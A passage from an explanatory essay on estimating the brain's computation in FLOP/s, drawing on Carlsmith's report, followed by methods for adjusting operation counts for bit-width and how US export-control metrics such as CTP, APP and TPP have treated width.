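Other estimates count the event as a full MAC, or two FLOPs, as in artificial neural networks, where each unit multiplies every input by a weight and sums the results. Carlsmith points out that a spike is either present or absent, so the multiplication is always by 1 or 0. With a weight of 0.3, a program could skip the multiplication and get the same total by adding 0.3 only when a spike arrives, so for individual spikes the choice between one FLOP and two is a counting convention.

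The multiplication is needed if the input is a firing rate, meaning an average number of spikes over some interval. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 spikes per second and a program measures its rate over 100 milliseconds. The program multiplies the rate by the weight and adds the product to the total, which takes two FLOPs. The neuron fires five times in that interval, so the program uses 0.4 FLOPs per spike. Carlsmith concludes that treating inputs as rates implies fewer than two FLOPs per spike.

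His argument depends on the interval containing several spikes. If the firing rate is *r* spikes per second and the interval lasts *T* seconds, the calculation takes 2/(*rT*) FLOPs per spike. At an average of 1 spike per second, at least 90% of the 100-millisecond intervals are empty, and a program that did the multiplication every time would use 20 FLOPs per spike. Skipping the empty intervals reduces this to about two. The argument therefore works best for neurons that fire in bursts.

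Neuroscientists still disagree about whether firing rates are enough or the timing of each spike matters. Some neurons in the owl's auditory system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds between sounds. But a neuron's response to the same stimulus usually varies from one trial to the next, and in one large simulation, changing a single spike reorganised the whole network's firing within half a second. Real brains tolerate disturbances of that size, which suggests that they don't depend on exact timing everywhere. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all. The answer has very little effect on the number of FLOP per synaptic event, as long as the program skips intervals without spikes.

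Real synapses are also unreliable. When a spike arrives, the chance that a release site releases any transmitter can range from below 10 percent to above 90 percent. Most network models leave this randomness out. A program that included it would need a random number for each event. Carlsmith expects this to add few FLOPs, because the probabilities follow a simple pattern, and Christiano thought a program could sample from an approximation with little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

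### The synapse's response over time

Modeling a synaptic event as a single addition assumes that the voltage changes instantly. In a real synapse, the transmitter opens channels that let ions into the cell, and the channels then close over several milliseconds, so the effect rises and fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar treated this time course as central to what a synapse computes. In a 2010 estimate, he allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for what he called a 20-millisecond second-order filter, a calculation that can turn a sudden input into a smooth response that rises before it decays. That would be two operations per millisecond, though Carlsmith is not sure exactly what calculation Sarpeshkar had in mind.

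Sarpeshkar added at least 10 FLOPs per spike for learning and rounded the total to at least 50 FLOPs per synaptic event. He multiplied 240 trillion synapses by 5 spikes per second to get 1.2e15 events per second, which gives 6e16 FLOP/s at 50 FLOPs per event. He presented this as a lower bound, but it assumes a firing rate five to fifty times the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that Carlsmith uses. At Carlsmith's rates, 50 FLOPs per event gives 1.2e15 to 1.2e16 FLOP/s.

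Carlsmith thinks the time course could plausibly affect when a neuron fires. He consulted two neuroscientists, Anthony Zador and Adam Marblestone, who thought models could either summarise it fairly easily or leave it out. Zador saw no need for the details. Marblestone warned that ignoring the shape of the time course altogether gives the wrong output, because it matters whether incoming spikes overlap and add up.

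If all the synapses on a neuron produce responses of the same shape, and the responses simply add together, a program can keep that shape with far fewer operations. It can add up the weights of the arriving spikes first and apply the filter once to the sum. At two operations per millisecond, the filter then uses 2,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e14 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. Filtering each event separately, at 40 FLOPs per event and 1e14 events per second, would use 4e15 FLOP/s. Both methods give the same voltage, so for synapses of this kind most of Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs per event are unnecessary.

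The shortcut fails when synaptic responses interact. The NMDA receptor, a type of channel found at many synapses, lets through a current that depends on the local voltage, and therefore on activity at nearby synapses. Shaul Druckmann, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, said that the receptor's slow response makes the neuron's behaviour more complex. In these cases, how much detail to include is a question about neuroscience.

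The top of Carlsmith's range is 100 FLOPs per event, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves 60 for anything else the simple model might miss. Support for this figure is weak because the only specific calculation behind it comes from one engineer, and the remaining 60 FLOPs don't correspond to any identified mechanism. A generous allowance suits Carlsmith's purpose of finding an amount of computing that would be enough. The middle of his range, 10 FLOPs per event, is less suitable as a best estimate of what a synapse does, because it averages a simple model with a safety margin.

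### Counting events or time-steps

All the operation counts so far assume that computation happens only when a spike arrives, which Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". A clock-driven program does 1/(*r*Δ*t*) times as many updates as there are events, where Δ*t* is the length of a time-step. With one-millisecond steps, it does 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second whether the brain is silent or active.

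The conversion also depends on the length of the time step. Chris Eliasmith, whose simulated networks can recognise digits, typically uses steps of one millisecond. Some simulations of simple spiking neurons need steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how large networks synchronise. Updating every synapse at each of these shorter steps would require 1e20 to 1e21 updates per second.

In the simple model, nothing at a synapse changes between spikes, so the extra updates add zero to the total and the choice only affects how operations are counted. A quantity that fades steadily doesn't require a clock either. If it halves every 10 milliseconds and the next spike comes after 50, a program can divide it by 32 in a single step. A clock is needed when the state of a synapse depends on surroundings that keep changing, such as the voltage in a nearby branch of the cell.

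Electrical synapses are channels that let current flow directly between two cells. Eliasmith suggested modelling them as connections that update at every time-step. With one-millisecond steps, an electrical synapse would need as many updates as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. Carlsmith notes that electrical synapses would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical ones to avoid dominating the count. Neuroscientists generally think they are much rarer, but Carlsmith gives no figure for how many there are.

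Simulators can combine time-stepped and event-driven updates. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' 2009 cortical simulator updates neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrives. They still projected that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 1e18 FLOP/s, so event-driven synapses don't guarantee a low total. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 1e18 FLOP/s for a spiking network is based on time-steps throughout. Carlsmith found that it doesn't match the method they used elsewhere in the same chart, which would give 1e19 FLOP/s (1e15 elements × 10 FLOPs per element per step × 1,000 steps per second).

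The choice between clock-driven and event-driven simulation also affects how much data a computer has to move. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors, not raw processing power. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights for 1e14 to 1e15 synapses fill 200 to 2,000 terabytes. A clock-driven program that reads every weight each millisecond has to move 2e17 to 2e18 bytes per second. An event-driven program that reads a weight only when a spike arrives moves 2e13 to 2e15 bytes per second.

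Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are always adequate, so his figures alone can't show which computers could run a model of the brain. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network whose weights would have filled about 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the network's connections at every time-step. This saved memory but required extra arithmetic, which neither the event-driven nor the clock-driven formula includes.

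Zanichelli and colleagues also set a stricter goal than Carlsmith does. They require an emulation to reproduce the brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail, whereas Carlsmith asks only that a system perform the same tasks. An emulation may therefore have to model processes that Carlsmith could leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations on clusters of graphics processors that approach the scale of the human brain, but with simplified biology, and they consider it unresolved which details an emulation needs.

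### The cost of the neuron itself

The computation needed to decide when neurons fire may not be negligible, even though the brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons. If a program updates synapses only when spikes arrive but updates neurons every millisecond, each neuron gets about a thousand times as many updates as each of its synapses, which roughly cancels the difference in number. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected this computation to be negligible because there are so many more synapses.

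The table shows how much the estimated computation depends on the choice of neuron model. The FLOP figures for Izhikevich's model and the Hodgkin–Huxley model come from a 2004 paper by Izhikevich, and Carlsmith did not check them.

| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit, which replaces a negative total with zero | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
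| Izhikevich's model, which uses two short equations | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks several ion currents | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 1.2e17 |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 2e7 | 1 ms | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| Detailed cell model of Hay and colleagues | about 1e10 per ms (very rough) | not given | 1e13 | 1e24 |

These totals depend partly on how operations are counted. The figure of 120 FLOPs for the Hodgkin–Huxley model is based on counting each exponential function as ten operations. All the totals are also for a program that updates every neuron at every step. Sarpeshkar instead counted 1,200 FLOPs per spike, enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for one millisecond. At 1 spike per second per neuron, his method gives 1.2e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, a thousandth of the figure in the table. Christiano suggested a compromise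 in which the program collects a neuron's inputs over several steps and then works out what the neuron would have done in that time.

Carlsmith uses 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing decisions and considers Izhikevich's model a decent default. He thinks running the Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron would be more than enough, partly because simpler models have predicted real spikes fairly well. In one set of laboratory tests, these models predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, a common cell type in the cortex. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, so the tests bypassed any processing in the dendrites, the branches that hold most synapses.

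#### Dendrites

Some dendrites generate spikes of their own, and inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the same inputs spread out. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of the cell limits how much computation these effects can add. Most of them amount to summing the inputs on a branch and then applying a non-linear function, one whose output isn't proportional to its input. A branching tree can't have more places where this happens than it has inputs.

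Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOPs, and applying a single non-linear function at the cell body takes another 10, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own function, and the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Even with one function for every input, the total would be only about eleven times the first.

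That calculation counts all 1,000 inputs at every time-step. If synapses are event-driven, so that the program updates them only when spikes arrive, dendrites increase the total by a much larger factor. At 1 spike per second, 1,000 synapses receive an average of one spike per millisecond, so the simple neuron needs 1 FLOP for its inputs and 10 for its function. A hundred branches would add 11 FLOPs each, or 1,100 in total, which is about 100 times the simple neuron's computation, even though the biology is the same in both calculations. Amodei's limit holds only if the program either updates every synapse at every time-step or can skip inactive branches.

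#### A network for each neuron

The best-known evidence for many more floating-point operations per synaptic event comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020). They gave random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large cell from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, which suggests that most of the difficulty came from those receptors.

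Carlsmith calculated the network's computation from its structure. The first layer combines 35 time-steps of input from 1,278 synapses in each of 128 channels, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, MACs. The other six layers take 128 × 35 × 128 each, or 3.4 million in total. He rounded the sum up to 10 million MACs per millisecond. At two FLOPs per MAC, that is 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron and 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain. But his table of neuron models lists 1e7 FLOPs per millisecond for the network and about 1e21 FLOP/s for the brain, which is consistent with counting one FLOP per MAC.

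Carlsmith's table has one higher entry, for a detailed cell model that Hay and colleagues published in 2011. He estimates that the model uses about 1e10 FLOPs per millisecond, which gives 1e24 FLOP/s for the brain, and calls this estimate especially rough. He multiplied the FLOPs used by Beniaguev and colleagues' network by about 1,000, because they had reported that it ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it replaced.

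Because the network is clock-driven, some of its MACs multiply by zeros, which represent the absence of a spike. If each synapse receives one spike per second, only about 45 of the first layer's 44,730 input values are spikes at any time step. Skipping the zeros would reduce that layer from 5.7 million MACs to about 5,700 additions. The other layers would still need 3.4 million MACs per millisecond, so the network's total would fall by only about 60 percent. Whether the remaining computation is necessary depends on how hard a real neuron's behaviour is to reproduce.

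The network may not be the right size for the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues describe its size as an upper bound and think that a smaller network probably exists. They also matched voltage and individual spikes very closely, which the brain's tasks may not require, and they imitated another computer model, not a living cell. Even if the network is the right size for that cell, multiplying its FLOP/s by 1e11 neurons assumes that every neuron is equally complex. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small granule cells with few synapses. Multiplying by only the 17 billion or so neurons elsewhere would give about 3e20 FLOP/s.

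Even if predicting a neuron requires a large network, the neuron might not be able to do everything the network can. Carlsmith makes the same point about a supercomputer that predicts a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a relevant test, teaching a single living neuron a task suited to such a network, like classifying handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Carlsmith treats the network result as interesting evidence for a high figure, but gives it little weight on its own.

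### Learning and the final range

The brain also changes its synaptic weights as it learns. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per event for this, in addition to the FLOPs for transmitting the signal. Simple "Hebbian" rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity of the cells on either side, take about 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. A model by Benna and Fusi, in which each synapse has several interacting variables, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30, though Carlsmith considers this very uncertain.

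Learning could also take less than 1 FLOP per event, because many of its processes are slow. Over two weeks, adult mice gained and lost only 3 to 5 percent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form. Changes that rare add little to the total even if each one takes a lot of arithmetic. Some other forms of learning depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. If their variables need updating at every time step, each FLOP per update would add 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and the channels are far more numerous. Carlsmith regards learning as one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate.

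His budgets for transmission, firing decisions and learning each have an upper end of 1e17 FLOP/s. He gives 1e13 to 1e17 for the whole brain instead of their sum, 3e13 to 3e17, because he thinks the sum would suggest more precision than the budgets have. He adds nothing for other forms of signalling, such as slow chemical signals and the activity of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), because they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted or less common.

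The similarity of the three budgets doesn't make the range more reliable. Carlsmith says he started with 1 FLOP per event and then noted that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover the other processes. The true requirement could also be below the range. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons may follow only about ten underlying variables, so a model might not need to represent each neuron separately. Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. It can stand for 1e14 events at 10 FLOPs each or 1e15 events at 1 FLOP each, so quoting it doesn't show how many FLOPs per event the writer has accepted.

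### A worked example

A brain with 1e14 synapses that each receive 1 spike per second would have 1e14 synaptic events per second. The table shows how many floating-point operations per second these events convert to under each choice, leaving out neurons and learning.

| Choice | Calculation | FLOP/s | Source of the difference from one addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One addition per event | 1e14 × 1 | 1e14 | None |
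| One MAC per event | 1e14 × 2 | 2e14 | Bookkeeping for single spikes; neuroscience if inputs are rates |
| Sarpeshkar's filter | 1e14 × 40 | 4e15 | Neuroscience, but mostly bookkeeping if synapses can share a filter |
| Carlsmith's upper budget | 1e14 × 100 | 1e16 | A safety margin for unknown neuroscience |
| One addition per synapse per millisecond | 1e14 × 1,000 | 1e17 | Bookkeeping, unless synapses change between spikes |

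The first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,000, the largest difference in the table, but for the simple model this does not change which spikes the program produces. A reader who finds estimates of 1e14 and 1e17 should therefore check whether time-steps explain the difference before looking for a disagreement about the brain.

Multiplying all these factors together would overcount the work. Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs already cover 20 milliseconds of activity, so applying them at every one-millisecond step would count the same operations up to 20 times and give 4e18 FLOPs per second. If the filter takes two operations per step, running it continuously at every synapse requires 1e14 × 1,000 × 2, or 2e17 FLOPs per second. The event-driven figure of 4e15 is 2 percent of that, because at 1 spike per second a synapse responds for only 20 milliseconds in every 1,000.

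Including the neurons raises the low estimates by the largest factor. For 1e11 neurons, Izhikevich's model requires 1.3e15 FLOP/s, which is 13 times the figure for event-driven additions but only about 1 percent of the figure for clock-driven ones. A total of 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain therefore assumes a neuron model that either needs very few operations per update or updates rarely.

### The missing bit-width

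None of these figures includes the precision of the operations. Reasonable evidence supports Carlsmith's guess, made in passing, of 8 bits for a synaptic event. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubted that a neuron's voltage can take more than about 100 distinguishable levels above the noise, which is between 6 and 7 bits. Estimates for the strength of a synapse range from 1 bit (two distinguishable values) to at least 4.7 bits (about 26 values).

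The 8-bit guess applies only to synapses. Carlsmith gives no width for the neuron models, and some of them probably need more than 8 bits. An 8-bit integer covering a voltage range of 100 millivolts has a resolution of about 0.4 millivolts. In a Hodgkin–Huxley model with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage often changes by less than half of that in one step, so the program would round the change to zero and the voltage could get stuck. Simulating a signal that carries 7 bits of information can therefore require wider arithmetic. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s includes both synaptic and neuron-model operations, so the argument for 8 bits covers only part of it.

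## Adjusting operation counts for operand bit-width

Carlsmith assumes 8-bit operations in his figures for synapses, while supercomputer ratings normally refer to 64-bit ones. Dividing one figure by the other therefore counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 64-bit one, which takes much more work. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers takes up far more chip area and uses far more energy than an 8-bit one. The computer also has to fetch eight times as many bits for each number.

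There are three common corrections. The linear rule multiplies the number of operations by the operand bit-width, which makes one 64-bit multiplication worth eight 8-bit ones. The product rule multiplies the number of operations by the product of the two operands' widths, which makes the same 64-bit multiplication worth sixty-four 8-bit ones. The threshold rule counts only operations at or above a chosen width.

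### Why a multiplier grows faster than an adder

The product rule follows from long multiplication. In binary, 13 is 1101 and 11 is 1011. Multiplying them by hand means multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which takes 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products. A one-bit product is 1 if both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single logic gate can compute it. The products form four rows, each shifted one place further left than the row above. The rows are worth 13, 26, 0 and 104, which add up to 143.

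Multiplying an *a*-bit number by a *b*-bit number involves *a* × *b* one-bit products, so doubling both widths quadruples the number of gates. The work of adding the rows of products grows in nearly the same way. According to *Computational Complexity Evaluation of Neural Network Applications in Signal Processing* (2022), multiplying by a *b*-bit weight takes at most *b* − 1 additions, and the shifts between rows need no extra hardware. Each addition is about *a* bits wide, so together they handle roughly *a* × (*b* − 1) columns of digits.

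Chip designers use shortcuts to reduce the work of multiplication. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022), for example, simulates multipliers with a "radix-4 Booth" design, which processes one operand two bits at a time and so needs only about half as many rows. This saves work at every width, but the work still grows roughly with the square of the width.

An adder has one small circuit for each bit position, which adds two digits and any carry from the position to its right. An 8-bit adder needs eight of these circuits and a 16-bit adder needs sixteen, so an adder's size grows in proportion to its width. This difference from multipliers matters for estimates of brain computation because the simplest model of a synaptic event is an addition, with no multiplication.

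### The formula for bit-operations

Researchers developed the product rule to compare quantised networks, which are neural networks that store their weights and activations (the signals between units) in only a few bits. The usual formula comes from Baskin and colleagues' work on UNIQ, a method for training such networks. For a layer in which every one of *n* inputs connects to every one of *m* outputs, it is:

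BOPs ≈ *mn* × (*b*ₐ*b*_w + *b*ₐ + *b*_w + log₂ *n*)

Here *b*ₐ is the bit-width of the activations and *b*_w is the bit-width of the weights. The layer does *mn* MACs, and the bracket gives the bit-operations per MAC. The first term, *b*ₐ*b*_w, covers the multiplication. The other three cover the addition to the running total, and their sum is the width in bits that the total needs. Each product can take up to *b*ₐ + *b*_w bits, and adding up *n* products can require another log₂ *n* bits.

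The table applies the formula to a layer with 1,024 inputs, for which log₂ *n* is 10.

| Width of both operands | Multiplication | Addition | BOPs per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1,024 | 74 | 1,098 |
| 8 bits | 64 | 26 | 90 |
| 4 bits | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 1 bit | 1 | 12 | 13 |

Going from 32 bits to 4 reduces the count by a factor of 8 under the linear rule (32/4) and 64 under the bare product rule (1,024/16). The full formula reduces it by a factor of 32 (1,098/34), less than the bare product rule does, because the addition shrinks much less than the multiplication. At 4 bits and below, the addition accounts for more than half the total.

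Published BOP counts are hard to compare because papers modify the formula in different ways. *Bayesian Bits* (2020) omits the addition terms on the ground that hardware commonly uses the same width for the running total whatever the operand widths. But a 32-bit running total adds 32 bit-operations to a 4-bit multiplication worth 16, so the omitted part can be twice as large as the part that remains. *Ps and Qs* (2021) multiplies *b*ₐ*b*_w by the fraction of weights that aren't zero. If half the weights in the 8-bit example are zero, this lowers the count from 90 to 58 rather than 45, because the addition terms stay the same. *QuantNAS for super resolution* (2022) multiplies FLOPs by the square of the width. If those FLOPs count each MAC as two operations, the result is double the one obtained from MACs.

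Dividing a published BOP count by the number of MACs can therefore help identify the rule behind it. *QONNX* (2022), which describes a file format for quantised networks, lists both counts for several sample networks. One, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, does 59,008 MACs. Its BOP count is 59,008 with 1-bit weights and activations and 236,032 with 2-bit ones. These are exactly one and four bit-operations per MAC, so the counts use the bare product rule.

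The same table lists MobileNet, a larger image-recognition network, with 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations, 557 million MACs and 74 billion BOPs. That is 133 bit-operations per MAC, whereas multiplying the two bit-widths gives 16 and the full formula would give about 34. The software may have treated most of the activations as 32-bit numbers, which would make the product 4 × 32 = 128, close to the reported figure. Whatever the cause, a reader who relied on the BOP figure would overestimate the 4-bit network's arithmetic several times over.

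Even a correct BOP count can miss large differences in hardware. If weights are restricted to powers of two, such as ½, 1 and 2, each multiplication only shifts the digits and needs no additions, but the product rule gives the same count as for any other weights of that width. *Artificial Neural Networks for Photonic Applications* (2024) makes this criticism and recommends converting every multiplication into equivalent additions instead. In *Computational Complexity Evaluation of Neural Network Applications in Signal Processing*, power-of-two weights reduced the number of equivalent additions by a factor of about 8.

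### Testing the rules against measured energy

Supporters of BOPs argue that BOPs track physical resources. *End-to-end codesign of Hessian-aware quantized neural networks for FPGAs and ASICs* (2023) cites earlier work in which BOPs accurately predicted the area of AI chips and, from that area, the power their arithmetic uses. A simple way to test this is to compare how much energy operations of different widths use.

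Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published the best-known energy figures in 2014, for a 45-nanometre process that was already several generations old. Jouppi and colleagues at Google added figures for a 7-nanometre process in 2021. The table gives both sets in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), with the ratio of the wider operation's energy to the narrower one's in brackets.

| Operation | Widths compared | Energy at 45 nm | Energy at 7 nm | Linear rule | Product rule |
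|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer addition | 8 and 32 bits | 0.03 and 0.1 (3.3) | 0.007 and 0.03 (4.3) | 4 | 16 |
| Integer multiplication | 8 and 32 bits | 0.2 and 3.1 (15.5) | 0.07 and 1.48 (21) | 4 | 16 |
| Floating-point addition | 16 and 32 bits | 0.4 and 0.9 (2.3) | 0.16 and 0.38 (2.4) | 2 | 4 |
| Floating-point multiplication | 16 and 32 bits | 1.1 and 3.7 (3.4) | 0.34 and 1.31 (3.9) | 2 | 4 |

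The linear rule fits the additions well and the product rule fits the multiplications well, as the derivation predicts. The table has no entries below 8 bits, so it doesn't show whether a 4-bit multiplication uses a quarter of the energy of an 8-bit one.

For floating-point numbers, the total width is only a rough guide, because the hardware multiplies the significant digits but adds the exponents. Jouppi and colleagues also measured bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, while half precision has 11. At 7 nanometres, multiplying two bfloat16 numbers uses 0.21 picojoules, compared with 0.34 for half precision, although both rules would count the two multiplications as equal because both formats are 16 bits wide.

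Neither rule allows for the difference between integers and floating-point numbers either. Before adding two floating-point numbers, the hardware has to line up their digits, so at 45 nanometres a 32-bit floating-point addition uses nine times as much energy as a 32-bit integer one. Moving synaptic additions from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers would reduce their energy from 0.9 to 0.03 picojoules, a factor of 30, where the linear rule predicts 4. (Papers on spiking networks often use this 0.9, along with 4.6 for a MAC, whatever widths their chips use.)

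Readers can also mistake a difference between operations for a difference between number formats. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 0.1 picojoules for 32-bit integers and 3.7 for 32-bit floating point at 45 nanometres, but omits that the integer figure is for addition and the floating-point figure is for multiplication. A reader could conclude that floating-point arithmetic uses 37 times as much energy as integer arithmetic. For multiplication alone, floating point uses 3.7 picojoules and integers use 3.1, a ratio of about 1.2.

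#### Including memory

Fetching operands often takes much more energy than operating on them, and the fetching energy grows linearly with operand width. Horowitz gives about 10 picojoules for reading 64 bits from a small on-chip memory, which is 1.25 picojoules for an 8-bit weight and 5 for a 32-bit one. Adding the integer multiplication brings the totals to 1.45 and 8.1 picojoules, a ratio of 5.6, which is much closer to the linear rule's 4 than to the product rule's 16. If the weights come from separate memory chips, at about 1,300 picojoules per 64 bits, the ratio is almost exactly 4.

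Newer chips strengthen this argument for the linear rule. *Exstill* (2026) reports that between 45 and 7 nanometres, the energy used for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, but the energy used to read a small on-chip memory fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, and the energy used to send a signal along a wire fell by less than half. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* gives the same 1,300 picojoules for separate memory chips in both periods.

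A brain model in which each event reads one weight from memory and adds it to a total would therefore fit the linear rule for both the read and the addition. The product rule suits models that multiply two wide numbers, such as a firing rate and a weight, on hardware that stores data near its arithmetic units.

### How US export control has treated width

The United States has needed an official way to adjust for bit-width for decades, because it restricts exports of computers according to how powerful they are. Two of its three successive measures of computing power have used versions of the linear rule, and the other used a threshold. None has used the product rule.

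#### Composite Theoretical Performance

For more than a decade before 2006, the official measure was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the agency that writes the export rules, gives the adjustment for a single processing unit as:

Theoretical performance = operations per second × (1/3 + width/96)

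A 64-bit operation counts as 1, a 32-bit operation as 2/3, a 16-bit operation as 1/2 and an 8-bit operation as 5/12. The formula is linear, but its constant term of 1/3 makes the weight fall more slowly than the width, so an 8-bit operation is an eighth as wide as a 64-bit one but counts for more than two fifths as much. Exporters also had to calculate the result for every width the processor supported and use the highest.

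By the 2000s, ordinary microprocessors had multimedia instructions that could split a wide unit into several narrow ones. Suppose a unit can do either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations at a time. If each 16-bit operation counts as 1/2, the 16-bit figure is 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the unit's rating doubles without any gain in 64-bit work. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that counting short operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two. The computer industry had similar complaints. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that most new desktop computers in 2004 had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS and that critics thought the measure no longer reflected the technology.

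#### Adjusted Peak Performance

The 2006 rule replaced CTP for computers with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. A processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers therefore has a rate of zero, however fast it is at narrower arithmetic. A MAC counts as two operations. The total is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to long lists of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The agency chose these weights to reflect how the two kinds of machine performed on real applications.

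This stopped short operands from inflating the figure, and it suited the original purpose of identifying machines for weapons design and other scientific simulation. It is a poor fit for AI chips, which do most of their computation at 16 bits or fewer.

#### Total processing performance

In October 2022, the agency added controls aimed at AI chips that again took bit-width into account. One threshold was 4,800 for the product of a chip's bit-width and its trillions of operations per second (TOPS). The same package defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, according to KPMG (2022). This definition weights each operation in exact proportion to its bit-width, whereas under the CTP formula, 150 petaflops at 32 bits would have been equivalent to 100 at 64 bits.

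Exporters objected that the rules didn't define an operation. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of MACs a chip can do per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 counts each MAC as two operations. The bit length is the width of the larger input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations counts as 16-bit. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the rules require the theoretical maximum value, and its own calculations assume that memory never slows the chip down. APP remains in use for computers because it covers performance across many chips, while TPP applies to one.

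Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion MACs. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The table shows how the three official rules treat the H100's number formats. It omits APP's weights and the CTP rules for combining several processing units.

| Format | Trillion operations per second | With CTP's width factor | Counted by APP | TPP |
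|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 67 | 67 | 67 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit floating point | 989 | 495 | 0 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 825 | 0 | 15,832 |

With CTP's factor, the chip's rating would be twelve times higher for its 8-bit speed than for its 64-bit speed. Its TPP is the same at 8 and 16 bits, apart from rounding, because halving the width doubles the chip's speed. With the product rule, it would have half as many bit-operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The practical advantage of a linear rating for chips like this one is that the exporter's choice between 8 and 16 bits hardly affects the result.

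The thresholds for individual chips date from October 2023. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives them as follows, where performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Control entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
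| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Two rules from 2026 use TPP at larger scales. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for chips destined for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

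Dividing 12 million TPP by the H100's 15,824 gives 758 chips. This is close to the roughly 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats from the news site TechCrunch. Another check comes from a January 2025 rule, never enforced and since rescinded, that gave many countries a quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates this quota with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each.

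### The rules applied to synaptic events

The product rule needs a bit-width for the weight and another for the activation, but a synaptic event has an obvious candidate only for the weight. Estimates of synaptic precision range from 1 bit to at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith assumes 8, so the weight might need 1, 5 or 8 bits. The activation's width depends on the model, since a single spike needs only 1 bit but a firing rate could need as many bits as the weight. The table applies each rule to 1e14 synaptic events per second, and its last two rows use the full formula for a neuron with 1,024 inputs.

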